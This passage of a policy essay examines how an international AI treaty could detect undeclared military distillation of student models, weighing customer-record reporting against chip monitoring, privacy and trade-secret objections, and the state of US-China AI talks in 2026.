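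The same rules would apply if the ministry downloaded an open-weight teacher model and produced the answers on its own chips. The ministry would have to submit a declaration, but there would be no provider to report it. If the ministry's state were also not a party to the treaty, the agency would have no claim against anyone.

#### The military and the company belong to the same state

This state is a party to the treaty and has promised to declare its student models, and the agency has as good a legal claim as when the provider is abroad. But nearly all the evidence is held by people who are working together. The company reports suspicious customers to a national unit, which belongs to the same government as the ministry, and the state signs its own end-use certificate. Nobody has lied about an identity or used a reseller.

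Bank reporting has a similar weakness when a government's own leaders are stealing. But FATF asks banks to take special care with foreign officials, and stolen money often crosses a border, where a bank outside the thief's control can notice it. The ministry's answers, by contrast, can stay inside one country or even one building.

Inspectors at the provider's data centre wouldn't see much either, since producing all of the ministry's answers takes about ten chips for three months. The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow American and Chinese auditors to work inside selected high-risk organisations. It would also protect whistleblowers, including officials and contractors, offer them asylum, and cancel any confidentiality agreement meant to silence them. Several people would know about the distillation, since someone at the company would have to prepare the data and someone at the ministry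 would have to train the model. But the draft protects people who report violations of the agreement or other activities that carry a serious risk of human extinction. Unless the treaty makes undeclared distillation a violation, an engineer who reveals an ordinary military student model might have no protection.

A routine declaration would be the easiest way to deal with this case. Companies often distil their own models, and a provider could list each student model and its recipient in the paperwork for the covered teacher model. The agency could then ask to test the student without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. But a government that wanted to hide a military model would leave it off the list, and the agency would have to rely on a whistleblower to find it.

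### Objections

One serious objection is that customers' queries would reach foreign governments. Prompts may reveal a company's unfinished product or what worries a ministry's planners. Providers already hold this text, but a treaty would create a new way for others to get it. The draft by Scher and colleagues is worrying because its technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. If a report to that body included a French ministry's queries, both governments would get them.

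The design should follow the banks' practice instead. Detailed records would stay with the provider or the national unit, and the agency would receive account links, volumes, subjects and dates. If it needed to compare a suspected student model with the logged answers, its staff could run the test on the provider's premises and take away only the result. This would greatly reduce the exposure, but the agency could still learn sensitive facts, such as that a ministry bought 5 million chemistry answers, and some governments would refuse for that reason alone.

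Companies would also worry about trade secrets. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that declarations of computing use would contain AI companies' core intellectual property, including weights and algorithms. The design needs less from providers, mainly customer records. The student model's developer would have to expose the model's weights, and would be right to fear theft. The draft's rules for training data, which include supervised access, access logs and a ban on inspectors removing storage devices, could also apply to the weights. Reports should be kept confidential because their details could teach distillers how providers detect them.

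The burden on researchers depends mostly on the minimum volume. University projects like *s1* would fall below a billion tokens, and larger ones would have to file a declaration rather than ask for permission. The draft is harder on researchers, because a regulator could apply its limits on research into cheaper training to much of the published work on distillation. But researchers in non-party states would fare worse under the new design, because providers might find it simpler to refuse them than to request certificates from their governments. An exemption for small purchases would help if providers used it.

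Others would prefer better chip monitoring or lower thresholds. Chip monitoring has the advantage of applying to every training method without requiring anyone to read customers' records. It also gets easier with time if factories track every new chip, but existing chips remain a problem. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude from its figures that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Even 100,000 such chips would be enough for 6,250 clusters the size of the ministry's.

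Lowering the limit on undeclared clusters would slow the ministry down but wouldn't stop it. Scher and colleagues suggest that a limit of eight H100s might become necessary. At the speed assumed earlier for the ministry's run, eight chips would finish in about five weeks. A single chip would take nine months, or about four months on the draft's more optimistic assumptions. The draft doesn't expect authorities ever to register clusters of one chip. It also cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, so any limit would have to keep falling to have the same effect.

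Chip monitoring is the better tool against large training runs, and a treaty that could include only one system should choose it. Customer records are better for finding the ministry, because a purchase of 32 billion tokens is easier to notice than 16 chips in a basement. This advantage lasts only while the best teacher models are closed. If an open-weight model is good enough for the ministry's purpose, neither system will easily find the ministry, and a treaty would have to restrict the publication of weights to change this.

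### The US-China talks of 2026

The two governments whose companies would supply most of the teacher models have begun discussing AI risks. At their September summit in Washington, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue for November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump also limited what the United States would share, telling reporters that he was "not looking to open it up" because his country was ahead.

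On 10 November Scott Bessent outlined the plans for the dialogue. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) lists exchanges on evaluating advanced models before release, on preserving human control, and on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. Bessent didn't say whether the channel was working. Distillation isn't on the list, although American officials had raised it with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July.

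The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, four days after Washington announced its rule on remote access to chips. China promised greater cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures against the new American restrictions. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the newspaper expects the two presidents to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

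The planned channel could help address distillation if the two governments agreed that a large campaign counts as an incident. An American company that traced fraudulent accounts to a reseller in China could have its government send the details to Beijing, and a Chinese company could have its government send similar details to Washington. Neither side would have to accept inspectors. This would be a small part of the reporting system, covering the unauthorised version of the ministry's case. An agreement to declare military student models looks much further away, given Trump's remark about not opening up.
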